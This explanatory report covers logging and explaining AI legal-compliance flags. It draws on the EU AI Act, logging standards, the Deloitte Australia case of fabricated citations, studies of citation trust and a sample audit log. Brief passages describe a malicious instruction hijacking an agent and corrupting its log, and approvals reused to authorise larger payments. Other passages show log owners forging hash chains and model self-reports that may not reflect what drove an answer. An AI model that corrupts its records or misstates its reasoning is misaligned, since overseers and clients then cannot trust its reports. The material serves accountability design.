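Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, the article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Those logs must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

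The article lists no fields for any other high-risk system, including legal and credit tools. It doesn't expressly require a provider to record which law the system retrieved, which version of that law it used or at what point the citation was added. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a gap between such general calls for traceability and the records an investigator needs. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage and the complaint arrives months later. The bank has to find out which model version and prompts were in use and who had approved them, but the evidence is scattered across configuration files and emails.

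Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-proof. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it without detection. This goes too far, since courts often weigh ordinary business records that someone could have edited. The article's author also has an interest in the claim, having begun building a tool to solve the problem. Still, a supplier that can prove its log is unaltered will have an easier time in a dispute.

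The order of acting and logging also matters. Arslan (2026) points out in *Janus* that an agent that acts first may crash before it logs the decision, or a malicious instruction may take control of it and corrupt the record. Arslan's system therefore stores the decision before it releases the action. The log can still preserve a mistake. If a model misreads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, every later check will use 4,000.

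The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with a legal dispute. CK won her case in the Austrian court in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years later. A company that had deleted its logs after six months could not have used them to explain her score. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, but data-protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. A firm should therefore choose a period that reflects how long people have to challenge its decisions, and be able to justify it.

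### The logging standards

Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives its number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and lists the European version as a final draft.

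The 2025 draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), *Artificial intelligence*, lists user requests and their outcomes, software errors, unusual inputs and human intervention among the events that can trigger a log entry. It imposes no fixed format. VDE summarises the information to record as error details, the steps taken to handle errors, and context such as timestamps and component identifiers. This information would help an engineer find out why a review failed, but it would not show why a successful review cited Article 33(2).

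A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, links logging to the AI Act. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. If the EU cites it in its Official Journal, systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. This schedule would leave suppliers about six months before the December 2027 deadline.

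Under the European draft, the provider determines how much traceability its system needs. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months. But the draft defines traceability as the ability of the authorities and the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition by recording that the approved version reviewed a contract at 10:14, returned "possible breach" and had no errors. The client would still not know whether Article 33(2) had influenced the flag.

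### Three flags, three sets of duties

The flag on clause 9.2 normally falls outside these duties. It concerns a term in a contract between two companies, and the GDPR's rights to an explanation belong to individuals. The names on the signature page are personal data, but the flag is not a decision about the people who signed. Contract review for a company is not on the Annex III list either. The company can still demand an explanation and logs in its contract with the supplier, and its lawyers also owe it professional duties.

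The answer can change if the same company uses the agent to check its employees' messages for breaches of policy. The agent may then count as a high-risk tool for managing workers, and Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply to an automatic dismissal.

If a flag leads a bank to refuse someone credit and no human makes a real decision, the applicant can rely on *Dun & Bradstreet* to ask how the bank actually used their data. Buying the assessment from another company does not necessarily avoid this, because the Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If an employee does make an independent decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but Article 86 of the AI Act may. Whether Article 86 applies also depends on the flag's purpose, because Annex III covers systems that assess creditworthiness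 but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The bank's GDPR duties do not depend on that distinction.

A court might use the same legal agent to decide a dispute over clause 9.2. Annex III covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, so a supplier that sells the agent for this purpose must build in the logging. A tool that only does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files, can fall outside the high-risk category. A law firm's use of the agent to prepare its arguments does not make the system high-risk, because the firm is not a court.

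Existing court tools may have more time to comply, because the European Union gives providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030, and courts presumably count as public authorities. Until then, a litigant may have to rely on the judge's written reasons, which may not show whether a tool suggested the cited article.

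## Explaining a flag to a client: the Deloitte report and studies of readers

EU law usually gives a company no right to an explanation of the flag on clause 9.2, so the company depends on its adviser for one. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte had to give its client, an Australian government department, an explanation of false citations in a report. The letters between them are now public.

### The report and its references

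Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that suspends or cuts the welfare payments of jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte to check whether the system followed the law and government policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

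Three days before that date, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links in the footnotes and three about page numbers. The department later released the list under freedom-of-information law. The report also cited works that did not exist, but those footnotes had no links, so a search for broken links could not find them.

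Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the fake titles when he read the report. He told Accounting Times that he recognised them as fake because he knew his colleagues' work. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about four of the cited works. Two were books that their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, had never written. The third was an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and the fourth was a real article by Terry Carney under a false title.

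Five days later the journalist asked about a court case the report cited, *Amato v Commonwealth*, which concerned Australia's automated "robo-debt" scheme. The report quoted "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26, on the evidence a decision-maker needs before claiming a debt. The judge's name is Davies, her orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quoted words do not appear in them. The case number the report gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

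The department then checked the references one by one. It marked more than forty entries in the final report for review, many of them for small errors such as a wrong date. One footnote cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the social security legislation, which do not exist. The department's table records each source's details and usually a link, but not the sentence it was supposed to support. Like the software that looks up article numbers, this check could find nonexistent sources but not real ones that failed to support the text.

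### What Deloitte told its client

Deloitte explained the errors to the Department of Finance in a letter dated 2 September. The employment department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. After the review ended, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

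Several of Deloitte's statements to the government turned out to be wrong or incomplete:

| Date (2025) | Deloitte's statement | What the correspondence shows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | The errors affect only the footnotes and reference list | The invented quotation was in the body of the report |
| 2 September | The employment department knows the cause of the errors | The department replied that nobody had told it about the AI, and Deloitte withdrew the statement on 12 September |
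| 26 September | The corrected report now records the agreed use of AI for technical work | By Deloitte's own account, the citation errors came from a different use of AI |

The third statement is accurate but unhelpful. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that the corrected version mentions only the approved tool. A reader would learn that AI had helped analyse code, but not that it had completed the citations.

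In a letter dated 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. It cited the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* in October that Deloitte would pay a partial refund, and a department spokesperson later confirmed it.

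Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October in a letter from its Australian chief executive, who accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

### If the findings do not depend on the references

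Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings were still valid. Its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion to the report, states that the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations".

This is plausible for the technical findings. Deloitte examined computer code, read internal documents and interviewed staff, and the statement cites those documents and interviews as the evidence for its analysis. A fault in the code would still exist even if a cited book about welfare law did not. But then the book contributed nothing to the finding, and the footnote misled any reader who took the book as the basis for it. Deloitte's claim resembles the removal test described earlier, except that Deloitte only asserted that the result would be the same without the sources and did not repeat its analysis to check.

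The authors may instead have used real works whose references the AI garbled. This fits Deloitte's account, in which staff gave the software a complete list of sources. It also fits the false Carney reference, which names the right author, journal, volume and year.

It fits the Crawford books less well. Six footnotes in the final report cited the first invented book, with page ranges from 45–6 to 122–5. Deloitte's first list of corrections replaced all six with the same co-written chapter and gave no page numbers. Deloitte replaced the second invented book with a 2020 collection of essays, while the department's checker suggested a book Crawford published in 2017. Authors who had relied on a particular page should have been able to identify it.

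Rudge drew a similar conclusion from the corrected report, where he found that "five, six or seven or eight" real references had replaced a single false one. This suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. If so, the new references are also post-rationalised citations, this time found by people, though they may still be correct.

Correcting a reference also doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Deloitte had cited Carney's article in support of a modular computer system, but the journalist pointed out that the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and argued that a modular system would leave more room for individual assessment. A reader would have to compare the article with the recommendation to decide who was right.

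The claim that nothing changed is weakest for statements of law. Unlike a finding about code, which the code itself can support, a statement about what a court decided depends on the judgment. If the quotation from the judgment is invented, the author must find other authority or withdraw the statement.

The same applies if an adviser corrects the citation in a flag on clause 9.2 from Article 33(1) to Article 33(2). The clause is still flagged, but the advice changes because the 72-hour deadline no longer applies. An adviser who says "our conclusion is unaffected" should also say what now supports the conclusion.

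### Citations increase trust, even when they are wrong

Deloitte's false references went unnoticed until a specialist read them. Experiments suggest that ordinary readers seldom check references but trust an answer more when it has them.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Three of the eight researchers work for Deloitte's US firm. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations that were the top results of a web search for the answer's text, while others saw citations picked at random from those for other people's questions.

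Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Subtracting one of their estimates from another gives an increase of about 0.13 for random citations. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but 0.13 is small compared with the margin of error. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

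Even the relevant citations came from a search run after the model had written its answer, so the sources could not have influenced the answers that participants trusted more.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), although checking just required moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but this doesn't prove that checking reduces trust, since people may check what they already doubt. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall either.

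A larger experiment found that invalid references increased trust in AI-generated answers as much as valid ones did. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults search results on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Some of the AI-generated answers had references, which the researchers randomly made either valid or invalid, for example by using broken or invented links. References increased trust more among people with less education.

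The two results may differ because of how the bad citations looked. A random link to a page on another subject is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but an invented link can look relevant. Mistaken legal citations, such as Article 34 of the GDPR in place of Article 33, usually look relevant too.

### Sources can also help readers catch errors

A source is useful only if it changes what readers accept, so a better experiment measures their decisions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave each of 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation of up to a paragraph, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources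 were real and mostly accurate.

The first two rows below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last row, calculated from the first two, shows the share of all questions that participants answered correctly.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
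| Participants' own accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers by six percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten. This is good evidence that accurate sources help, although most people still accepted the wrong answers.

Whether to add an explanation depends on how often the system is right. If the agreement rates stayed the same for a more accurate system, adding an explanation to the sources would improve decisions when the system was right more than about 57% of the time and worsen them when it was right less often. The exact figure comes from trivia questions and may not carry over to contracts. Still, a firm whose flags are mostly false alarms has reason to show clients the clause and the rule without an explanation arguing for the flag.

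Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. People who choose to open sources may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). For example, Theta's explanation of the South America question said "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Only three explanations had contradictions, so the result may depend on those questions.

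Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them took its responses as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation", reasoning that a citation implied the information came from that source. A client who sees "Article 33(2)" beside a flag may well make the same assumption.

### Showing the passage

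Few people open links, so an adviser can show them the relevant passage instead. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, using facts that an AI system had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group of participants checked them against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third against a language model's explanation.

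Participants who saw the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the facts about as accurately. Those who read the model's explanations also saved time but caught fewer errors. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each fact, including the false ones. The explanation in a compliance flag is similar, because its purpose is to support the flag.

The full article seemed to work better for more complex facts. A quoted sentence is probably enough for Article 33(2), but a client given a quotation from a long judgment may need the surrounding pages to see who is speaking.

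*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was warm than when it was neutral. Although all participants had access to fact-checking tools, some checked every answer and others checked none.

Users of commercial products also rarely check references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system tested. Satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references.

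### Lay readers of legal advice

None of these experiments involved a client with a contract, and people may be more careful when their own money is at stake. There is less evidence on legal advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) asked people how willing they would be to act on advice written by ChatGPT or by UK lawyers. Lay people could tell the two apart but still favoured the model's advice. It is easier to say in an experiment that you would act on advice than to do it, and the study does not show that the preferred advice was worse.

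*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for real legal problems. A minority mentioned checking the advice, for example by asking a second model or other Reddit users. The study infers that the rest acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them, but some may have checked it without saying so.

Encountering errors may make readers more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The students described their own habits, however, and the cause could run the other way, because students who check more are also more likely to find fabrications.

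### What lawyers must tell clients

Deloitte is not a law firm, and it tells readers not to rely on its statement as legal advice. But lawyers' professional rules directly address the two failures Deloitte admitted, which were poor review and not telling the client about its use of AI.

Most US states base those rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed, to consult the client about how to pursue the client's aims, and to explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions. Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 applies a similar duty to work done by people who are not lawyers, including outside suppliers.

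ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) quotes its standard that the right amount of review "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer may check less if earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on the tool, but trust in the tool is not enough. A firm that had tested an agent on hundreds of breach-notice clauses under the GDPR could justify a lighter check on the next one, but those tests would provide little evidence about the agent's flags under Saudi law.

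The opinion requires a lawyer to disclose the use of AI if the client asks, and to consult the client if the output will influence a significant decision. It does not require her to explain the tool's reasoning, although some commentary says it does. She has to explain why clause 9.2 is a problem, but not how the model came to flag it. If she tells the client that "the system applied Article 33(2)", she is making a factual claim that she usually cannot support.

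Supervision is harder when an agent carries out several steps by itself. A lawyer who reviews only the finished flags will not see the clauses that the agent wrongly passed. To make reasonable efforts under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, a firm would probably also have to review a sample of the contracts that the agent did not flag.

### A client note for clause 9.2

The note below is 142 words long. The lawyer is invented, and the 48-hour limit is the company policy from the earlier example.

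> Clause 9.2 may breach Article 33(2) of the GDPR. It lets your payroll supplier report a data breach to you "within ten business days" of becoming aware of it, but the article requires notice "without undue delay after becoming aware". The law sets no number of days, but we think two weeks is too long, because the supplier only has to establish that a breach has occurred before telling you. We suggest the wording "without undue delay after becoming aware of the breach, and within 48 hours at the latest". The 48 hours come from your own policy, not the GDPR. An AI system raised this flag. Maria Jansen, a lawyer, compared the clause with the official text of the article on 4 December 2026 and agrees with the flag. We do not know whether the article led the system to raise it. The system may miss similar clauses.

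A poor note could be shorter and sound more certain:

> Our AI has found a serious violation in clause 9.2. After applying the GDPR step by step, it determined with 96% confidence that the clause breaks the 72-hour limit in Article 33. See also Articles 5, 24, 28, 32 and 34. We know this can sound alarming, but you're in safe hands!

The second note applies the controller's deadline to the supplier. A client could not tell this from the note because it quotes neither the clause nor the article. The table compares the two notes and gives the evidence for each choice.

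| Good note | Poor note | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the clause and the rule together | Quotes neither | Irons and colleagues found that short passages supported judgments about as accurate as the full text did |
| Explains the conflict briefly, after the quotations | Asserts a violation | In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones |
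| Cites one provision | Cites six articles | Ding and colleagues found no significant gain in trust from five citations over one |
| Suggests new wording | Suggests nothing | No experiment; Rule 1.4 requires enough explanation for an informed decision |
| Names who checked the citation, and when | Names nobody | Readers checked under 10% of cited answers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, and Deloitte's own review missed false references |
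| Admits that the cause of the flag is unknown | Claims that the AI applied the GDPR | Nine of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues observed took responses as an account of how the AI reached them |
| Gives no confidence score | Gives 96% | Alrajeh found that models were highly confident in most of their fabricated citations |
| Has a neutral tone | Reassures the client | *The Decision to Verify* found more agreement with wrong answers from a warm chatbot |

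The evidence for citing only one provision is the weakest. Ding and colleagues also found that 59 of 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 who saw a single citation. More citations may prompt more checking, although the mouse is also more likely to land on a citation by chance when there are more of them. For clause 9.2, the better reason to cite one article is that only one article sets the supplier's duty.

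The admission about the cause might lead a client to take a sound flag less seriously. Li and Aral found that highlighting how certain an AI system was reduced trust in its answers, even when the highlighting indicated high confidence. The good note limits this risk by stating the lawyer's own view of the clause separately from what she doesn't know about the software. The admission would not be enough for someone whose credit application a bank had refused automatically, since *Dun & Bradstreet* entitles them to learn the procedure actually applied.

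No study has tested a note like this one as a whole. A law firm could do so by giving notes in both styles to staff without legal training, with wrong provisions planted in some of them. The firm should count both the errors readers catch and the sound flags they reject, because a note that made readers doubt everything would also lead them to catch the errors.

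## A decision log for one compliance flag

The client note on clause 9.2 names the lawyer who checked the flag and states that nobody knows why the system raised it. Suppose the company leaves the clause unchanged, and a year later the payroll supplier takes nine business days to report a breach. The company then asks its law firm how the firm arrived at the warning. By that time Maria Jansen may have left the firm, the vendor has probably changed the agent's model and prompts, and the 72-hour deadline in Article 33(1) may have become 96 hours. The firm can therefore answer only from the records it stored in December 2026.

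### The questions that decide what to store

| A reviewer's question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the system see? | A hash of the document, the clause's location and wording, every search query and every passage returned |
| Which version of the law did it use? | The article and paragraph, the date of the text and the date on which the firm copied it |
| Which system was it? | The exact versions of the model and prompt, and the settings |
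| What did it produce? | The output word for word, and whether the search came before the verdict |
| What did anyone check? | The results of existence, support, removal and swap checks, or "not run" |
| Who decided, and why? | The reviewer's name, decision and reasons |
| What did the client learn? | The note exactly as sent, and any later corrections |
| Would the system give the same answer again? | The number of repeated runs and their results |

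A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the contract changes its hash, so a matching hash shows that the contract in the archive is the one the agent read. The firm can store only the hash of a document it keeps elsewhere, such as the signed contract. But it must store the agent's output in full, because no other copy exists and nobody can rebuild a text from its hash.

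Firms could easily leave out the passages that the search returned but the agent did not cite. Reviewers often need these most, because they show whether the right provision was available. The entry "not run" is clearer than an empty field, which could mean that a test failed, passed or never took place. If the log covers only flags, nobody can later investigate a clause that the agent wrongly passed, so every passed clause needs at least a short entry.

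### A sample record

The record below combines the log entries for the flag on clause 9.2. The identifiers and results are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
RECORD 412         compliance flag, 4 December 2026

DOCUMENT
  File             payroll data-processing agreement, version 3
  SHA-256 hash     9f3a...c21e
  Clause           9.2, page 14
  Wording          "The Supplier may notify the Customer of a
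                   personal data breach within ten business days
                   of becoming aware of it."

SYSTEM
  Agent            release 2.8
  Model            M-2026-10-15 (exact version, not "latest")
  Prompt           version 17, hash 41d0...7be2
  Settings         temperature 0, five passages per search
  Approved use     A-88: GDPR contract review in English;
                   a lawyer checks every flag

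SEARCH             09:14:05
  Query            "processor notify controller personal data
                   breach time limit"
  Returned         1. GDPR, Article 33(2)
                   2. GDPR, Article 33(1)
                   3. EDPB guidelines (2023), on processors
                   4. GDPR, Article 34(1)
                   5. GDPR, Article 28(3)(f)
  Law version      in force 4 Dec 2026, copied 1 Dec 2026
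  Passages         full text stored, hash c87b...0f14

OUTPUT             09:14:11, verdict and citation together
  Text             "Possible breach. Clause 9.2 allows ten
                   business days. Article 33(2) GDPR requires
                   the processor to notify the controller
                   without undue delay."
  Reasoning        provider's summary stored; no full trace

CHECKS
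  Existence        passed, automatic, 09:14:12
  Support          passed, M. Jansen, 11:32
  Repeat runs      not run
  Removal, swap    not run

DECISION           M. Jansen, lawyer, 11:32
  Result           agrees with the flag
  Reasons          "Two weeks is too long. The supplier only has
                   to establish that a breach has occurred."

CLIENT NOTE
  Text             version 2, stored in full, hash e5a9...33d8
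  Approved         M. Jansen, 11:48, for this hash only
  Sent             11:50
  Corrections      none

CHAIN              entries 4120-4127, last hash 27de...4c05

LATER ENTRY        18 December 2026, tests by P. Novak
                   Runs out of 20 that flagged clause 9.2:
  All passages                                         18
  Without Article 33(2)                                17
  Without Article 33(2) and the EDPB passage            5
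  Question names Article 34(1) instead                  3
```

The later entry leaves the original "not run" in place, so a reviewer can see that the firm had no test results when it wrote to the client. The new results suggest that the retrieved rule influences this flag. Removing the article alone made almost no difference because the EDPB passage repeats the rule, but removing both cut the flags from 18 to 5. The tests are evidence of how the system usually behaves, but the model could still have answered from memory in the run on 4 December.

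### Diagnosing a wrong flag

On 11 December the same agent reviews a catering supplier's contract, in which clause 12.4 has the same wording as clause 9.2. This time the flag reads "exceeds the 72-hour limit in Article 33(1)". The client receives it, asks the supplier for a 72-hour limit, and learns from the supplier's lawyer that the Article 33(1) limit doesn't apply to processors. The firm then compares the two records.

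| Field | Clause 9.2 | Clause 12.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and settings | M-2026-10-15, version 17 | The same |
| Search query | "processor notify controller personal data breach time limit" | "personal data breach notification deadline" |
| GDPR provisions returned | 33(2), 33(1), 34(1), 28(3)(f) | 33(1), 34(1), 33(4), 33(5) |
| Existence check | Passed | Passed |
| Support check | M. Jansen | Not run, under waiver W-12 |

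The model and prompt had not changed, but the second query left out the word "processor", and the model never received Article 33(2). The citation to Article 33(1) passed the existence check because that provision is real. Nobody compared the provision with the clause, because waiver W-12 let staff skip that check for wording a lawyer had already reviewed, and Jansen had reviewed the wording, though not this citation.

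The missing passage is a likely cause, though the model might have chosen the 72-hour deadline even if it had been given Article 33(2). To check, the firm adds Article 33(2) to the stored passages and runs the review again twenty times. If most runs now cite Article 33(2), the firm should repair the search. If most still cite Article 33(1), better retrieval won't help, and the firm has to change the prompt or the model. The waiver has to be removed in either case. If the log had stored only the cited passage, the firm would have known that the model received Article 33(1), but not that Article 33(2) was missing.

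### Approvals and waivers in the same log

An ordinary technical log would not have contained waiver W-12, which would probably have been in somebody's email. Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that stores such decisions beside the technical events. It has three types of entry for them:

- An **approval** authorises something, such as using a model for a particular purpose.
- A **risk waiver** permits a departure from a normal control, within a stated time or scope.
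- An **attestation** is a person's statement that something is true, for example that a licence covers a dataset.

Each entry records who made the decision, why, what it applies to and any supporting documents. Compliance staff can add entries from a command line without editing the application's code.

All events share core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The core has no field for a statute or its version, but an industry can add its own required fields and rules. Ojewale and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring an approval before any high-risk deployment. A legal version could require a support check before any client note. That rule would have marked W-12 as an exception on the day someone granted it.

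They also wrote a small open-source program to show that the design works, but did not test whether auditors find the records useful. They acknowledge that an audit trail offers traceability, "not causal explanation".

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities from an international meeting, includes auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. They advise developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that cover rejected plans and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions".

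A log cannot fully provide that last item. Software can record that Article 33(2) was in the input and that the model wrote "I relied on Article 33(2)". The tests on hints and swapped authorities showed that the second entry is evidence only of what the model wrote. Evidence that the article influenced the model has to come from tests such as those in the later entry of record 412.

Bengio and colleagues also describe giving users their own ledger of what an agent did, in addition to the operator's internal log. For clause 9.2, the client's version could contain the clause, the rule, the reviewer's decision and any corrections, but leave out the prompts and other clients' data. This would help the client challenge a flag as well as read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace an agent's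 action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. It reviews 89 sources and finds that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

### Storing the approval before the note goes out

Arslan's Janus system holds an agent's action until the log contains the decision that permits it. In a law firm, the action would be sending the client note:

1. The agent proposes to send a particular text.
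2. A fixed rule checks the log and finds that the text needs a lawyer's approval.
3. Jansen approves it, and the system stores her answer.
4. The rule checks the log again, finds the approval and stores its own decision.
5. The system releases the email.

Arslan tested the design on fifty invented loan applications with one language model. When the model's prompt included its lending limit, neither Janus nor an ordinary agent paid a loan whose declared amount was over the limit. When the limit appeared only in the company's policy, the model approved six such loans. The ordinary agent paid all six and Janus paid none. A fixed check on the amount stopped the payments, and the log let an auditor confirm each refusal later.

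While designing this experiment, Arslan found a serious fault in Janus. The system attached a person's approval to an attempt at a task rather than to the exact proposal, so approval for a payment of 100 could count for a payment of 1,000,000. An earlier audit had not revealed the fault because it checked each decision separately. Arslan then found five ways around the first repair. In a law firm, the same fault would let the agent rewrite a note after Jansen had approved it, so record 412 ties her approval to the hash of one text.

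### Hash chains and what they miss

A log is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it unnoticed. Both designs address this with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n* − 1), record *n*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *h*(*n*) is the hash stored with entry *n*, and the chain begins from a fixed value. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function, and Arslan uses BLAKE3.

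In a toy version, each entry is a number, the starting value is 0, and *H* multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the first entry from 12 to 13.

| Entry | Content | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Lawyer's decision | 45 | 29 | 60 |
| Client note | 8 | 34 | 25 |

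Every later hash changes, so an auditor who recalculates the chain finds that it no longer matches the stored values. With this toy function, a forger could hide the change by also altering the second entry from 45 to 14, which brings its hash back to 29. Finding such a substitute is not feasible in practice with SHA-256. Arslan's software verified a log of 100 million events in just over four minutes.

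The chain still leaves several ways to mislead a reviewer:

- **Rewriting everything.** Whoever controls the log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Digital signatures stop outsiders from doing this, but not the holder of the signing key.
- **Cutting off the end.** If the firm deletes the last two entries, the remaining chain is shorter but valid.
- **Leaving things out.** The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.
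- **Recording something false.** If Jansen clicks "support check passed" without opening the Regulation, the chain preserves her false entry perfectly.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has shortened the log. It can rule out deletions at the end only if the auditor knows the correct last hash from another source. Arslan acknowledges this limit and also acknowledges that Janus cannot stop its operator from writing a second, false history.

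A law firm can reduce the first two risks with little effort by sending the client the latest hash with each note. In the toy example, the client would hold the number 34. If the chain uses a secure function such as SHA-256, the firm cannot later rewrite or delete any entry logged up to that point and still produce the hash that the client holds. The client doesn't need to see the entries, and learns nothing about the firm's other work from the hash.

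### Running the review again

A reviewer in December 2027 may want to repeat the original review. The fixed parts of the system are easy to repeat, but the language model's part is harder. Looking up Article 33(2) or comparing 336 hours with 48 gives the same result from the same stored data, so Arslan's auditors can recalculate every decision by Janus's fixed rules without running the model.

Providers withdraw old models, and a firm that uses a hosted model cannot keep a copy. It may have the exact input from 2026 but no model to run it on. A newer model's answer would show only what the newer model does, so the firm should run its repeat, removal and swap tests while the original is still available. With an open-weight model, it could instead archive the model and the software that runs it.

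Even the same model can answer the same question differently. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Answers can still vary at zero because computers round their calculations, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. If "possible" and "no" are almost equally probable as the first word of a verdict, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

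A different answer on one rerun therefore doesn't prove the log is false. If the agent flags clause 9.2 in 90% of runs, one rerun in ten will fail to flag it although nothing has changed, so twenty runs give a better comparison than one.

A stored reasoning trace doesn't solve the problem, and the firm may not have one, because some providers show customers only a summary, which another model may have written. The log should label any summary as a summary, or a later reader may mistake it for the model's own words.

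### What a fuller log costs

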